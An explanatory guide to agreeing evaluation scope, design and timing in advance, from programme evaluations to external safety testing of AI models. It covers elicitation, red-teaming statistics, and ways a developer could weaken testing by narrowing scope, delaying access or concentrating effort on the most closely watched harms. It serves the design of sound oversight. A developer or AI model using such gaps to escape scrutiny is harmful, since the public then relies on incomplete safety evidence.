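# Agreeing the scope, design and timing of an evaluation with external evaluators before fieldwork begins

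## What is agreed before an evaluation begins

An evaluation is a systematic assessment of a programme, policy, organisation or product. It examines what happened, how far that matched what was intended, and why. Governments use evaluations to decide whether a scheme deserves more money, and aid agencies use them to account to donors. Governments and AI companies have recently begun to use them to find out whether a new AI model could help someone do serious harm. The organisation with the most at stake often brings in an outside evaluator, and the two agree beforehand what the evaluator will study, by what methods, and when the results will appear. They hope this will prevent the evaluation from covering or reporting only part of what matters, and the report from arriving after the decision has been made.

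The commissioner is the body that orders the evaluation, pays for it or grants access for it. The external evaluator is the person or organisation from outside the evaluated body that carries it out. Being external does not make an evaluator independent, because the commissioner may still choose the questions, hold the data and decide who wins the next contract. The United Nations Evaluation Group (UNEG) is a network of the evaluation offices of UN agencies. Its *Norms and Standards for Evaluation* (2016) call for two kinds of independence. Evaluators should be free to state their findings without harm to their careers, and the evaluation office should be separate from management and able to publish on its own authority.

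Other people also rely on the report but usually have no part in agreeing its terms. The *Magenta Book* (2026), the UK government's central guidance on evaluation, lists eight groups with an interest in the findings, including the bodies that scrutinise public spending, the people a policy affects, and the public.

### From terms of reference to publication

In an invented example, a labour ministry pays for a twelve-week training course for people out of work for more than six months. It has told parliament that the course will improve six things: the share of trainees in work a year later, their earnings, how long they keep their jobs, how much they draw in benefits, their mental health, and total employment in the area, which will not rise if employers hire trainees in place of other applicants. In October of the third year, the finance ministry will decide whether to extend the course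 nationwide. The labour ministry wants an outside evaluation in time for that decision.

The commissioning ministry begins by writing terms of reference, which state the evaluation's purpose, questions, timetable and products. They also set the initial scope, meaning the questions and outcomes that the evaluation will cover and those it will leave out. For an AI model, the scope also includes which risks to evaluate, and which version of which system. The UK government wants departments to include the timing of any decision that the findings will inform, and to indicate what they will publish and when. *Evaluation Terms of Reference* (2026), from the Global Green Growth Institute (GGGI), an intergovernmental organisation that supports low-carbon development, goes further on exclusions and says the commissioner should list the topics it has placed out of scope and briefly explain why.

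The ministry's analysts drop the sixth outcome, whether trainees displace other applicants, because an evaluator would have to compare whole towns to measure it and the budget does not cover that. The choice is defensible, but if the ministry does not record it, a finance official who reads the final report two years later will see good employment figures for trainees and no sign that anyone considered the effect on other applicants.

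After winning the contract, a research firm writes an inception report, which sets out the design that both sides must accept before fieldwork, when the evaluator collects evidence. Under the *Guideline for Inception Phase of Evaluations* from South Africa's Department of Planning, Monitoring and Evaluation (DPME), the evaluator records in this report how both sides have agreed to interpret or revise the terms of reference and the firm's proposal. The technical core of the report, according to GGGI's *Evaluation Inception Reports* (2026), is a table called the design matrix. For each question, the evaluator enters the evidence needed, its source and the methods of collecting and analysing it, so an outcome without a row will not be measured.

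GGGI allows no data collection until a manager has approved the inception report. From then on, that report replaces the terms of reference, and GGGI judges the evaluator's performance against it. Suppose the firm discovers that the ministry holds no earlier data on trainees' mental health, and replaces the question about it with a vaguer one about their "experience of the course". Once the ministry approves the new wording, the firm can do everything the report requires without measuring mental health. GGGI guards against this by asking for a written justification of every change to the questions.

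An evaluation can also lose planned data during fieldwork. For example, two training centres fail to hand over attendance records. Approval of the inception report comes six weeks late, which pushes the follow-up survey into August, when few people answer, and the firm cancels the second round. Evaluators know these hazards well, and GGGI tells its managers to plan around public holidays, fasting periods, elections and cyclone seasons, and to secure government permissions before the contract starts where they can.

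The firm then sends the ministry a draft, and the ministry sees results for the first time. Trainees found work faster than similar people who did not take the course, but most had left those jobs within five months. An official suggests that the figures on job retention are "too preliminary" for the main text. Under *Evaluation Implementation and Use*, from the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), the evaluation manager checks the draft against both the terms of reference and the inception report. Reviewers put their comments in a separate "audit trail", not in the draft itself, so the official's comment would at least be recorded.

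The contract partly determines what happens next. If the firm holds a publication right, it can publish its findings without the ministry's approval. A contract may also allow redaction, the removal of specified information at the commissioner's request. Depending on how tightly the clause is worded, redaction can protect trainees' privacy or let the commissioner hide an embarrassing table. GGGI promises to publish the inception and final reports within two months of the final report. Those two months begin only when the report is final, so a commissioner can spend half a year on comments without missing the deadline.

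Real timetables are less tidy than the invented one. The evaluation unit of the Green Climate Fund, which finances climate projects in developing countries, examined the Fund's approach to gender. The unit presented its methods to the Board, staff and outside groups in webinars in March 2026, published its approach paper in April, and sent a factual draft to the Fund's secretariat in May (Green Climate Fund, 2026). Because the draft came only about a month after the approach paper, an outsider could not tell from these dates alone whether the unit had fixed its design before or after it began to collect evidence.

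### Three ways to lose coverage and two ways to be late

Coverage is partial when an evaluation fails to examine, or to report, part of what its purpose requires. An evaluator can therefore follow the plan exactly and still produce a partial evaluation. Not every omission is a failure, however. GGGI recommends three to six main questions because an evaluator with fewer questions can answer each of them properly.

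In the training example, the displacement question was left out at scoping because nobody asked it. A prior agreement does little to prevent this kind of omission and may even make it harder to fix, since the evaluator can then rightly say that the question was outside the contract. The agreement helps only if somebody with a different interest, such as the finance ministry, sees the draft terms while they can still change, which is easier when the commissioner has written down what it is excluding.

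Both sides wanted to know about mental health, but it was lost during the work because a vague question and a cancelled survey left no data. A precise plan helps more in this case, because it makes the gap a deviation from what was agreed, which the evaluator can disclose and justify or leave unstated. Some deviations are improvements, and the UK government expects evaluators to modify a design when the policy changes during the evaluation. Others can't be prevented by planning, such as people not answering a survey in August.

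The firm could measure job retention and then leave it out of the report. Choosing which outcomes or analyses to report in light of their results is called selective reporting. It is the problem that a prior list of outcomes exposes most directly, because readers can compare the list with the report and see what is missing. They can do this only if they have the list. If the commissioner publishes the inception report along with the final report, readers can make the comparison, but only after the work is finished.

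Findings are late if they are published or delivered after the agreed date, or after the decision they were meant to inform. If the firm delivers in September as agreed, but the finance ministry has moved its decision forward to July, the report meets its contractual date but is too late to be useful. If the decision instead slips by three months, a report delivered a month after its contractual date still arrives in time. UNEG ties timeliness to the decision and asks evaluators to know whose decisions they intend to influence. An agreement on dates therefore needs some way of tracking the decision itself. The UK government gives that job to the board that runs the policy, which should tell the evaluators when a decision point moves.

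### A contract, a registration, a plan and a journal's promise

People use "agreed in advance" and "preregistered" for several arrangements that bind different parties. Preregistration broadly means recording a study's plan before the results are known, with a date that others can verify. A contract between a ministry and an evaluation firm need not do that, and the two parties can amend it at any time by mutual consent without breaching it.

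Public registration lets outsiders know that a study exists. *Transparency in Government Evaluation Research* (Blumenau, Nila and Rigterink, 2026), an annex to the Magenta Book, explains that British departments must enter every planned evaluation in a public Evaluation Registry within twelve weeks of internal sign-off and before the first round of data collection. An entry needs only a title, the type of evaluation, a short description of the policy and an expected publication date. From an entry with only these details, a journalist would know to ask in November where the report on the training course was, but not that it should cover job retention.

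A pre-analysis plan is a detailed statement, made in advance, of outcomes, measures, exclusions and statistical tests. The British annex calls the statistical part a statistical analysis plan. Blumenau and colleagues say the plan should be detailed enough for a third party to carry out the analysis from it without help. For the training course, the firm would have to define "earnings", for example as average monthly pay in the tenth to twelfth months after the course, taken from tax records, with people out of work counted as zero. It would also have to decide whether someone who quit in the first week counts as a trainee. It could include conditional rules, such as using a different method if more than a fifth of the sample drops out. These would let it respond to the data without picking the method that makes the course look best.

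Economists in particular often register a trial without a plan for analysing it. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, point out that the plan is optional in the American Economic Association's registry for randomised trials, experiments that assign people to a programme by chance. About half of those who register attach one, and nobody vets it. Psychologists, by contrast, generally mean a plan when they say preregistration. A reader who sees only a registration number in an economics paper may assume the researchers were far more constrained than they were.

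The strongest commitment is a registered report, in which a journal's reviewers judge the questions and methods before the study runs. The editor then agrees to publish whatever the results, provided the researchers do what they proposed. This removes much of the reason to hide a disappointing result, but the review takes time that a ministry with a decision due in October may not have.

| Commitment | Who can see it | Who can change it | What follows a breach |
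|---|---|---|---|
| Private contract, including terms of reference and inception report | Commissioner and evaluator; outsiders only if one of them publishes it | The two parties by consent, or the commissioner where the contract allows | The injured party can withhold payment, demand more work or go to court; outside readers have no claim |
| Public registration | Anyone | Whoever made the entry; many registries keep earlier versions | Outsiders can ask why no report has appeared |
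| Pre-analysis plan | Anyone, if the researchers publish it; otherwise those with access to the archive | The researchers, who should date and explain each amendment | Readers can discount an unexplained change, if they can find the plan |
| Journal's acceptance in advance | Editors and reviewers at first, readers later | The researchers, with the editor's consent | The journal can withdraw its acceptance |

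A government evaluation can combine these. Blumenau and colleagues describe the Health-Led Trials, a British study of employment support for people with mild to moderate health conditions, which is similar to the invented course. Before the service began, its evaluators published a protocol that defined the primary and secondary outcomes, and they recorded later changes as amendments. For a small evaluation of the Office for Value for Money, a team within the Treasury, the evaluators published a looser plan that fixed the measures of success but left some flexibility on method. Blumenau and colleagues accept alternatives to full public preregistration in some cases. Evaluators can keep an internal, time-stamped archive for low-stakes work, or lodge a copy of the plan with the government's Evaluation Task Force, so that an outside body can confirm the date without the plan being made public.

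### From clinical trials to AI models

Preregistration took hold in medicine, where a drug company could run several trials and publish only the favourable ones. The United States opened a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000. In 2004 the editors of leading medical journals announced that from 2005 they would stop publishing trials that sponsors had not registered at the outset. Social scientists followed about a decade later. The American Economic Association opened its registry in 2013, and Brodeur and colleagues cite a count of more than 2,165 trials in it by January 2020, 1,153 of them registered in advance. Registered reports spread through psychology in the same years.

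Programme evaluators already had terms of reference and inception reports, but these came from contract management and mainly protect the client. Medicine contributed a record that protects readers who were not involved in the agreement. Its influence on evaluation is still visible. Blumenau and colleagues refer British officials to SPIRIT 2025, a checklist for clinical trial protocols, and the Health-Led Trials are registered in ISRCTN, a registry that began with medical research.

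The habit is newer in AI testing, and preregistration protocols written for the field are newer still. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which Britain's AI Security Institute wrote in its first year or so of work, is an early statement of the aim. The institute, a government body that tests advanced models, said it hoped eventually to define in advance which test results would put a model above a danger threshold.

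An external safety evaluation of an AI model broadly resembles the job-training study. The developer gives the evaluator access, and the evaluator runs tests for a limited period before a decision, usually about the model's release. The AI Security Institute concentrated on four areas: misuse in chemistry, biology and cyberattack; effects on people and society; a model's ability to act on its own; and the strength of the developer's safeguards. Its testers put large sets of questions to a model and graded the answers automatically. They also gave the model software tools and set it tasks such as finding a hidden string of text in a target computer system. Specialists tried to get dangerous help from it, and in some studies people attempted a task with the model while others used only existing tools such as a search engine.

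All of this depends on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, extra training and effort that evaluators use to bring out what a model can do. A low score may mean that the model is weak or that the evaluators ran out of time. The agreed scope therefore has to include how much effort the evaluators will put into elicitation, which has no close counterpart in the job-training study. Access matters as well, and some developers now allow embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with almost as much access as an employee.

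Time and coverage trade off more sharply here than in the ministry's case. The AI Security Institute described three tiers of testing. Automated tests took a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting; a standard round with manual work took one to two weeks; and the deepest round, with full teams of specialists and sometimes studies of human users, could take several weeks. Testers moved up a tier only when the lighter tests found something worrying or surprising. If the parties write that rule down beforehand, it works like the conditional clause in a pre-analysis plan, and an outsider can check whether the trigger was met. Otherwise, an outsider cannot tell whether a deep test was skipped because the results made it unnecessary or because there was no time for it before launch. Even with a written rule, the lighter tests may miss a capability that the deeper ones would have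 found, which the institute listed as an open question.

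## Theory: when a prior agreement can prevent omission and delay

Suppose that the invented training course has no effect on anyone, and that the research firm measures ten outcomes. It tests each at the usual 5% level, so each test has a 5% chance of showing an effect through random variation alone. If the tests are independent, the chance that none of them shows an effect is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the firm has about a 40% chance of finding at least one effect that does not exist. For k outcomes, that chance is 1 − 0.95^k. About half of these false effects would make the course look harmful, so a ministry that wants only favourable results has about a 22% chance of getting at least one.

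Olken (2015), in *Promises and Perils of Pre-Analysis Plans*, imagines a "nefarious researcher" with 100 variables to choose from. Even if the programme has no effect, five of them will show significant results on average, and the researcher publishes those and drops the rest. Honest researchers face a milder form of this problem. They have to decide whether a recorded height of 20 metres is a typing error, how to define each outcome, and which background characteristics to adjust for, and they can often see how each choice changes the result.

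With a plan, the firm can name one primary outcome before the data arrive, which brings the chance of a false result on that outcome back to 5%. If it needs all ten outcomes, it can test each at 0.5% (the Bonferroni adjustment), though it will then miss more real effects. It can also average the ten into an index, but Olken warns that policymakers may not know what to do with a change in an index. Even without adjustment, a reader who sees all ten results can tell that one success alongside nine failures is weak evidence.

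The 40% figure assumes that the outcomes are independent, but earnings and months in work tend to rise and fall together. When outcomes move together, the chance of a false result is between 5% and 40%, so the plan removes a smaller risk.

### When the commissioner would rather find nothing

A ministry that hopes for a success gains from more tests, but a developer about to release an AI model may hope for a clean result, which is more likely with fewer tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes companies that pursue capability, speed and market position while also judging when their own systems are too risky to release. Developers also have some reason to want problems found, since a dangerous model can lose its developer customers and lead to lawsuits. The same paper notes that British and American government testers have found problems that developers then fixed before release.

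Suppose a model has a real danger, and each of ten independent tests would detect it with probability 0.3. The chance that all ten miss it is 0.7^10, or about 3%. If the evaluator runs only three, the chance of missing it rises to 0.7^3, or about 34%, even if nobody hides or distorts a result.

That calculation treats the tests as interchangeable. If three of them each detect the danger with probability 0.65 and the other seven each with probability 0.15, the average is still 0.3, but a developer who keeps only three of the weak ones raises the chance of a miss to 61%. An agreement that fixes only the number of tests would allow that choice.

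Independence between tests matters even more here than it did for the training course. Suppose the evaluators' elicitation is equally likely to be good, in which case each test detects the danger with probability 0.6, or so poor that no test can detect it. Each test still has a 0.3 chance of detecting the danger overall. But ten tests all miss it 50% of the time and three tests all miss it 53% of the time, so the extra seven add almost nothing. An agreement would do more good by securing better elicitation than by adding tests. Tests with different weaknesses are also more useful than ten versions of the same one.

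The Bonferroni adjustment can also make an evaluation more likely to miss a danger. Ten tests that each give a false alarm 5% of the time will give at least one in 40% of safe models, and a developer can reasonably object to that. But if the evaluator responds by requiring stronger evidence for a positive result, and each test's chance of detecting the danger falls from 30% to 10%, all ten together will miss it 35% of the time, about as often as three of the original tests would. A better agreement would keep the sensitive tests and specify how the evaluator will recheck a positive result.

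### What a clean result shows

Suppose the evaluator asks a model for dangerous help n times and it never complies. If the true rate of harmful answers is p and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time. So 100 clean trials put an approximate 95% upper bound of 3% on the rate, but they provide little evidence about a danger that appears once in a thousand attempts.

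Drug researchers call this the rule of three and use it to decide how many patients they need. In *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, the researchers planned for 1,250 patients and calculated that if none had liver problems, the rate would be below 2.4 per 1,000. But they expected about 16 cases in such a population, so they added a comparison group to tell whether the drug was responsible. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of any report of zero harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied, and for how long.

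The rule applies separately to each subgroup. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* makes this point about patients of different ages and sexes, and it also holds for categories of danger. If only 20 of 520 clean prompts concerned biology, the upper bound for biology is about 14%, much higher than the bound for all 520.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this reasoning to red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a system into harmful behaviour. AdvBench, a widely used test set, contains 520 adversarial prompts. If a model answers none of them harmfully, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, or roughly one in 174. That is useful evidence against a true rate of 1%, because a model with that rate would pass all 520 prompts only 0.5% of the time. A model with a true rate of one in 1,000 would pass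 59% of the time, and a model with a rate of one in 10,000 would pass 95% of the time.

| True rate of harmful answers | Chance that 520 prompts all come back clean | Prompts needed to bring that chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 |

The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts. Kaur concludes only that a developer can calculate, before running such a test, which claims it could support, not that these tests are useless.

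An evaluation can contain fewer independent trials than prompts. Test writers often produce prompts by varying a template, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. With 25 prompts per template and a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones, so the bound is nearer 2% than 0.57%. Similarly, a human expert who sends a hundred messages, each building on the last, has run one trial. Kaur also points to the model card for Claude 2, an earlier Anthropic model, which reported four harmful cases among 328 prompts. The testers had sampled five answers per prompt, but the card did not report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful, which is the figure a user would care about.

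Skilled elicitation can substitute for a large number of test prompts. Kaur gives an illustrative case in which a skilled campaign draws out harm from 90% of models that pose an elevated risk and from 10% of acceptable ones. In that case, one campaign that draws out no harm is as informative as about 4,400 prompts that draw out none from an ordinary test set aimed at a one-in-1,000 danger. To know those percentages, evaluators have to try the method on a reference model they already know has the capability, so an agreement has to provide for one.

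One harmful answer in 520 can support opposite conclusions, depending on which harm rates are compared. If the comparison is between 1% and 0.5%, the result favours the lower rate, because a model with a 1% rate should give about five harmful answers. If the comparison is between 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result favours the higher rate. A developer that picks the comparison after seeing the result can therefore choose the more favourable one.

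This is why Kaur wants evaluators to register the harm categories, the rates they aim to detect, the sampling method and the decision criteria in advance. The criteria also determine the size of the test. A regulator who starts undecided and considers an unsafe release a hundred times worse than a needless delay would need 915 clean prompts for a harm rate of 1%, but 92,097 for a rate of one in 10,000. If the budget covers only 2,000 prompts, the parties can learn before testing that a clean result will not settle the question for the rarer harm, and look for other evidence.

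Kaur asks for registration before the decision to deploy, which is too late if the developer has already seen the results. The parties need to fix the criteria before testing starts to prevent the results from being reframed. Kaur's argument is also purely statistical and uses assumed harm rates. It shows how a criterion chosen after the results are known could mislead, but not how often developers choose one that way. A clean result on one set of prompts also doesn't limit the harm rate on a different set, such as the requests of real attackers.

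### Ten days late

A developer promises access on 1 March and plans to release its model on 22 March, which gives the evaluator 21 days. The software connection does not work until 11 March. If the release date is fixed, the evaluator has 11 days left.

The loss of testing is worse than it appears from those figures. Suppose setting up takes five days and writing the report takes four, however much testing is done. The original window left 12 days for testing, and the shortened one leaves two. If the plan was to run ten tests in 12 days, the evaluator can now finish only one, and on the earlier assumptions the chance of missing a real danger rises from 3% to 70%. The report still appears on time, so readers can't tell from its date that testing was cut.

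The parties could instead agree that the evaluator gets at least 21 days from the day its access works. The same delay would then move the earliest release to 1 April without cutting the tests short. The developer would also have a reason to get the connection working, because a delay would postpone its own launch. Under a calendar deadline, the evaluator loses ten days of work when the developer is slow, and the developer may even benefit.

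However, a minimum period needs a definition of "working". A developer could start the period with a system that allows too few queries an hour, or supply an older version of the model and replace it on day 15. The agreement can prevent this by starting the period only when the evaluator confirms in writing that the agreed version runs at the agreed speed, and by pausing it during outages. The developer also needs protection, because an evaluator who works slowly or never gives that confirmation could delay a release indefinitely. A deadline for checking access and a neutral person to settle disputes would remove most of that risk.

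Minimum periods also work better when the party commissioning the evaluation controls the date of the decision, as an AI developer usually does with a release. The labour ministry does not control the date of the finance ministry's October decision, so giving the research firm ten more days may make the report too late to use. In that case, the parties can rank the questions in advance, so that the firm drops the least important ones first, and require the firm to state in its report how many days it lost and what it left out. The evaluation still covers less than planned, but the decision-makers know what is missing.

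### What makes an agreement bind

A commissioner who would gain by dropping a result has a reason to keep to the agreement if the penalty for breaking it, multiplied by the chance that someone notices, exceeds the gain. If outsiders check one report in ten, the penalty has to be more than ten times the gain. Much of the detail in a good agreement makes a breach easier to notice.

The agreement has to be specific, because nobody can notice a breach if the wording permits anything. Olken's test of specificity is to give the plan to two programmers, who should prepare identical outcome data without asking any questions. The training firm's question about trainees' "experience of the course" would fail this test badly.

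The plan also needs a date that the parties cannot alter. A registry supplies one automatically, which proves when they wrote the plan, and the American Economic Association's registry lets researchers keep a plan private temporarily or permanently. But if only the commissioner and the evaluator can read the plan, they can agree to ignore part of it, so someone else needs to see it too. The plan need not be public. In the training example, showing it to the finance ministry would be enough, because the ministry has its own reason to want the missing results.

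Somebody has to compare the plan with the report, which is tedious. *In Praise of Moderation* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2020) looked at 25 randomly chosen plans from the registry, which ran from one page to thirty. It argues for short plans, partly because readers have limited time and a long document with several amendments can bury what matters. It also suggests a "populated" plan, a brief public document that a checker can read in minutes, in which researchers give the result of each planned analysis or explain why they could not do it.

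Finally, breaking the agreement must have consequences. In American drug regulation, according to Olken, a drug that fails on its primary outcome will generally not be approved on the strength of a secondary one. Few evaluations have a comparable sanction, but the evaluator's right to publish can serve as one, since the evaluator can report that a developer withheld promised access. An agreement that lacks one of these features may change little. For example, Brodeur and colleagues found no evidence that registration without a detailed plan reduces selective reporting.

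An agreement can also help an evaluator who wants to resist pressure. Olken observes that researchers often become close to the governments and organisations they work with, which makes a disappointing result awkward. If both sides have already settled how to judge the programme, the researcher can point to that agreement when an official asks for a kinder interpretation.

### A narrow scope, faithfully delivered

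If an agreement prevents a commissioner from withholding results, the commissioner has more reason to limit what the evaluation covers. Suppose the developer facing ten tests proposes only three, and the evaluator accepts because it wants access now and another contract next year. They write a precise plan, file it with a registry and publish the complete results on time. The agreement meets every condition above, but the evaluation still misses the danger 34% of the time, or 61% if the developer picked weak tests. Surveys of evaluators can help establish whether commissioners often bargain like this.

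Economic theory gives some reason to take the possibility seriously. *Identification Design* (2025) models a researcher who influences a decision by choosing how to study a question, with no sampling error to exploit. Targeting statistical significance is therefore not the only way to manipulate evidence. In some versions of the model, if the researcher can bring about a decision with some design, they can also do so with one that reveals almost everything. A nearly complete scope may therefore still mislead if the small part left out would have changed the decision. In the training example, that part could be the question about displaced workers.

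A further difficulty arises when the evaluated body can change what it does after learning the scope. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (2026) treats this as a game. An auditor first decides how closely to observe each measure of harm, within limits that protect the privacy of people in the data, and the developer then responds. The developer has an incentive to put its effort into the measures observed most closely, so harm elsewhere can go unnoticed. The setting is narrower than a whole safety evaluation, but the incentive would be similar for a developer that knows its evaluator will test for help with cyberattacks and not for help with fraud.

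This is in tension with the need for a specific plan. The evaluator can ease that tension by telling the developer which categories it will test, at what detection rates and with how much effort, while keeping the prompts secret. An independent body can hold the prompts, as Kaur proposes, and a registry can hold a sealed copy so that the evaluator cannot change them later.

The scope needs a different remedy, because both parties may be unwilling to widen it. A regulator or another outside body could set a minimum list of risks. The agreement could also reserve part of the testing period for whatever the evaluator thinks worth examining beyond the listed risks.

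### The case against rigid plans

Some economists who know pre-analysis plans well are wary of them. Olken imagines a paper with one main table and ten follow-up tables, each of which can show a positive effect, a negative effect or no effect. If every question depends on the previous answer, a complete plan would have to cover 3^10, or 59,049, possible analyses, almost all of which the researcher would never run. He recommends specifying one or a few primary outcomes and their statistical methods in advance, and leaving most of the rest open.

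Writing a detailed plan also takes time from other preparation. Banerjee and colleagues, who were early users of such plans, note that in the rush before an experiment starts, researchers may have to choose between refining the plan and testing whether people understand the survey questions, and they often cannot fix a bad survey later. For most studies, they consider the registry's basic fields sufficient, but they make an exception where a party has a substantial stake in the result. Olken, a member of that group, likewise sees a "huge advantage" in planning when a partner has a vested interest. Commissioned evaluations usually fall under this exception.

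Unforeseen events can also make even the best plan inadequate. Olken recalls a study of school scholarships in Kenya in which lightning struck a school. Some community members blamed the organisation running the programme, and several schools withdrew. No reasonable plan would have included a rule for that. In an example from Banerjee and colleagues that is closer to the invented one, most people leave a job-training course before finishing it. A firm that mechanically reported the planned estimate of the effect on earnings would tell readers very little about what the training does for those who complete it.

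The objection about unexpected findings is harder to answer. In principle, researchers can test an unplanned result as a hypothesis in a new study, but Olken argues that social scientists rarely have the money for that, so a rule that discounts all exploratory work would discard much of what they learn. He also doubts that the problem is bad enough to justify such a rule. He reads the evidence as showing that a nominal 5% risk of a false positive in economics was really only about 7.25%, partly because billions of dollars do not depend on a single figure the way they can in drug trials. This is less reassuring for a national programme or a major AI release.

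Coffman and Niederle (2015), in *Pre-analysis Plans Have Limited Upside, Especially Where Replications Are Feasible*, have more confidence in replication than in pre-analysis plans. They argue that three to five replications will correct even very wrong beliefs, including when some replicators are biased. This is a strong argument where studies are cheap to repeat and there is time to repeat them. A finance ministry with an October deadline, or a developer three weeks from release, will usually have only one evaluation to rely on.

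Exploratory work is also less of a statistical problem when the aim is to find dangers. If an evaluator stumbles on a prompt that reliably produces instructions for a weapon, others can run it again and have an expert check the instructions. The capability is real even if nobody planned to look for it. But to estimate how often the model would give such answers to ordinary users, the evaluator still needs to fix the sample in advance.

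Disclosed amendments answer much of the objection about unforeseen events, especially if the evaluator reports the planned analysis beside the new one where possible. Banerjee and colleagues advise amending the plan at only one or two milestones, because readers soon lose track of a plan that changes every week. Most economists seem comfortable with disclosed changes. Sarfati and Vilfort (2025), in *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans*, cite a survey in which 83% of experimental economists supported openly disclosed deviations.

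Disclosure does not always make the new figure trustworthy, however. Sarfati and Vilfort show that it depends on why the researcher departed from the plan. If the firm changes its measure of earnings because a better method has appeared, readers can accept the new estimate without adjustment. If it reports an extra estimate only when that estimate is impressive, the figure will tend to be too high even when everyone is honest. Suppose the true effect is as large as the typical random error in the estimate. If the firm reports the result only when it is positive and statistically significant at the 5% level, the published figure will average about two and a half times the true effect. Sarfati and Vilfort offer a statistical correction, but it requires the researcher to state which results would have led to the extra analysis.

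Evaluators can also write the plan in stages. American drug regulators let companies settle the statistical details after a trial has started, as long as nobody has separated the data by who received the drug. The training firm could similarly fix its outcomes before fieldwork, then decide how to treat extreme values after looking at the earnings data without knowing who took the course. For researchers who struggle to write plans, a World Bank blog post recommends splitting the sample. They explore one part freely, write a plan based on what they find, and test it on the rest.

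An AI evaluator could use half of its prompts to improve its elicitation and keep the other half for the final count. This would make the estimated harm rate less precise, because the upper bound doubles from about 0.57% with 520 clean prompts to about 1.1% with 260.

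## Official rules and templates for commissioned evaluations

The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), a charity that funds trials in English schools, has some of the most detailed rules for agreeing an evaluation in advance. Under its *Evaluators Guide* (2025), the EEF settles the design with the evaluator and the "delivery team" that runs the teaching programme under test. They hold a workshop on how the programme is supposed to work, then two three-hour meetings on how to evaluate it, and the EEF circulates notes of what they agreed. The EEF's Grants Committee must approve the design and the budget before the evaluation can begin.

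The EEF, the evaluator and the team whose programme is being tested make the key decisions together. The programme team knows what is practical in a classroom, but it also has a reason to prefer outcomes on which the programme is likely to do well. The EEF mediates, and its evaluation manager later checks the written protocol against the meeting notes. The EEF then publishes the protocol. If the design changes, the evaluator updates the protocol, and the EEF keeps every version, labelled, on its website.

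Evaluators may not change the design or the statistical approach without the EEF's written agreement. This stops an evaluator from quietly dropping an outcome. The evaluator and the EEF could still agree to drop one, but a reader who compares the published versions would notice. The EEF's template for pilot studies, the *Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2022), also has a version history. For studies without random assignment, the EEF prefers detailed rules in advance but accepts in its *QED study plan template* (2025) that evaluators may need to depart from them, provided they explain why.

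Some of this planning happens after fieldwork has started. Evaluators submit the statistical analysis plan about three months after assigning schools at random. By then pupils may have taken their first tests, though nobody should have begun the analysis. The EEF sets no deadline for publishing the protocol. Evaluators have about three months after the last set-up meeting to write a first draft, while schools usually start signing up soon after that meeting. In stricter British government guidance, Blumenau and colleagues want the statistical plan written before data collection starts whenever an evaluation collects new data.

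The EEF fixes less about when results will appear. The grant agreement gives dates for the evaluator's payment milestones, but the EEF drafts the reporting timetable only two to three months before the first draft of the report is due. Review typically takes another three to six months, while the evaluation manager compares the draft with the latest protocol and analysis plan, and two outside reviewers rate how far readers can trust the estimated effect. The EEF then publishes reports in batches that roughly follow the school terms. A report that just misses the spring batch may come out after schools have settled their plans for September.

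The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF) enforces its requirements mainly through payment. It pays for a milestone only once it has evidence that the evaluator completed the work, and it withholds the final payment until the evaluator has archived the data. The guide contains no matching penalty for the EEF if it publishes late.

The Youth Endowment Fund, which pays for programmes to keep young people out of violence, has a similar arrangement. Under its *Policy on the grantee evaluator relationship*, the organisation under evaluation may comment on the report but cannot insist on changes. The fund's agreement with the Home Office requires it to publish a report on every project it funds, according to its *Evaluation reporting and publication policy*. The Home Office can therefore object if a report never appears, but evaluators may not publish any findings before the fund does, even if the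 fund is slow.

### Registries check the entry, not the design

Economists usually register their randomised trials with the American Economic Association, which founded its registry with J-PAL, a research network that promotes such trials. The registry held over 7,400 entries by its tenth anniversary, according to J-PAL's *Celebrating a decade of the AEA RCT registry*. McKenzie (2025), in *Pre-registration and trial design*, put the total above 10,000.

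The AEA RCT Registry's *Registration Guidelines* require a trial's dates, outcomes, experimental design and planned number of observations, among other fields. Reviewers check that an entry is clear and consistent, usually within a day or two, but do not assess the quality or ethics of the research. McKenzie notes that authors decide how precisely to state their main outcomes, so the training firm could enter just "earnings".

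The registry dates every later change to an entry. J-PAL's *Trial registration* explains that researchers can hide the analysis plan and some other fields until the trial is complete. One change log from the AEA RCT Registry (2025) shows that researchers made their private analysis plan public in August 2025.

An orange clock icon marks trials that researchers registered before the intervention began, but the registry also accepts finished trials. The association's journals require registration but not in advance, so researchers can meet the requirement after they know the results, though they won't get the icon. Researchers must enter the trial's end date but not a date for publishing results, so readers can't hold them to a publication deadline.

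In 2013 the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which funds studies of development programmes, opened a second registry, the Registry for International Development Impact Evaluations (RIDIE). It was designed to include studies without random assignment. These often use existing data, so a registration date alone is not enough to establish that the researchers registered before seeing the results. RIDIE therefore classified entries by whether the researchers had obtained or analysed the data before registering.

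### British departments and their overlapping guidance

British guidance is inconsistent about whether a department must publish its evaluation plan. The Government Social Research profession's *Publication protocol*, last updated in 2022, calls for "advance publication of research protocols and analysis plans". The Evaluation Task Force's *Guidance on using the Evaluation Registry* likewise makes publishing planned evaluations the default. But Blumenau and colleagues, writing for the same task force in 2026, recommend publishing plans only where proportionate. They cite changing timetables, the cost of publishing plans for small studies, and commercial or security concerns.

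The 2026 Magenta Book adds to the confusion. It cites the 2015 version of the publication protocol, and its summary of the rule on prompt release does not mention publishing plans in advance, so an official who would rather keep a plan private can cite it in support.

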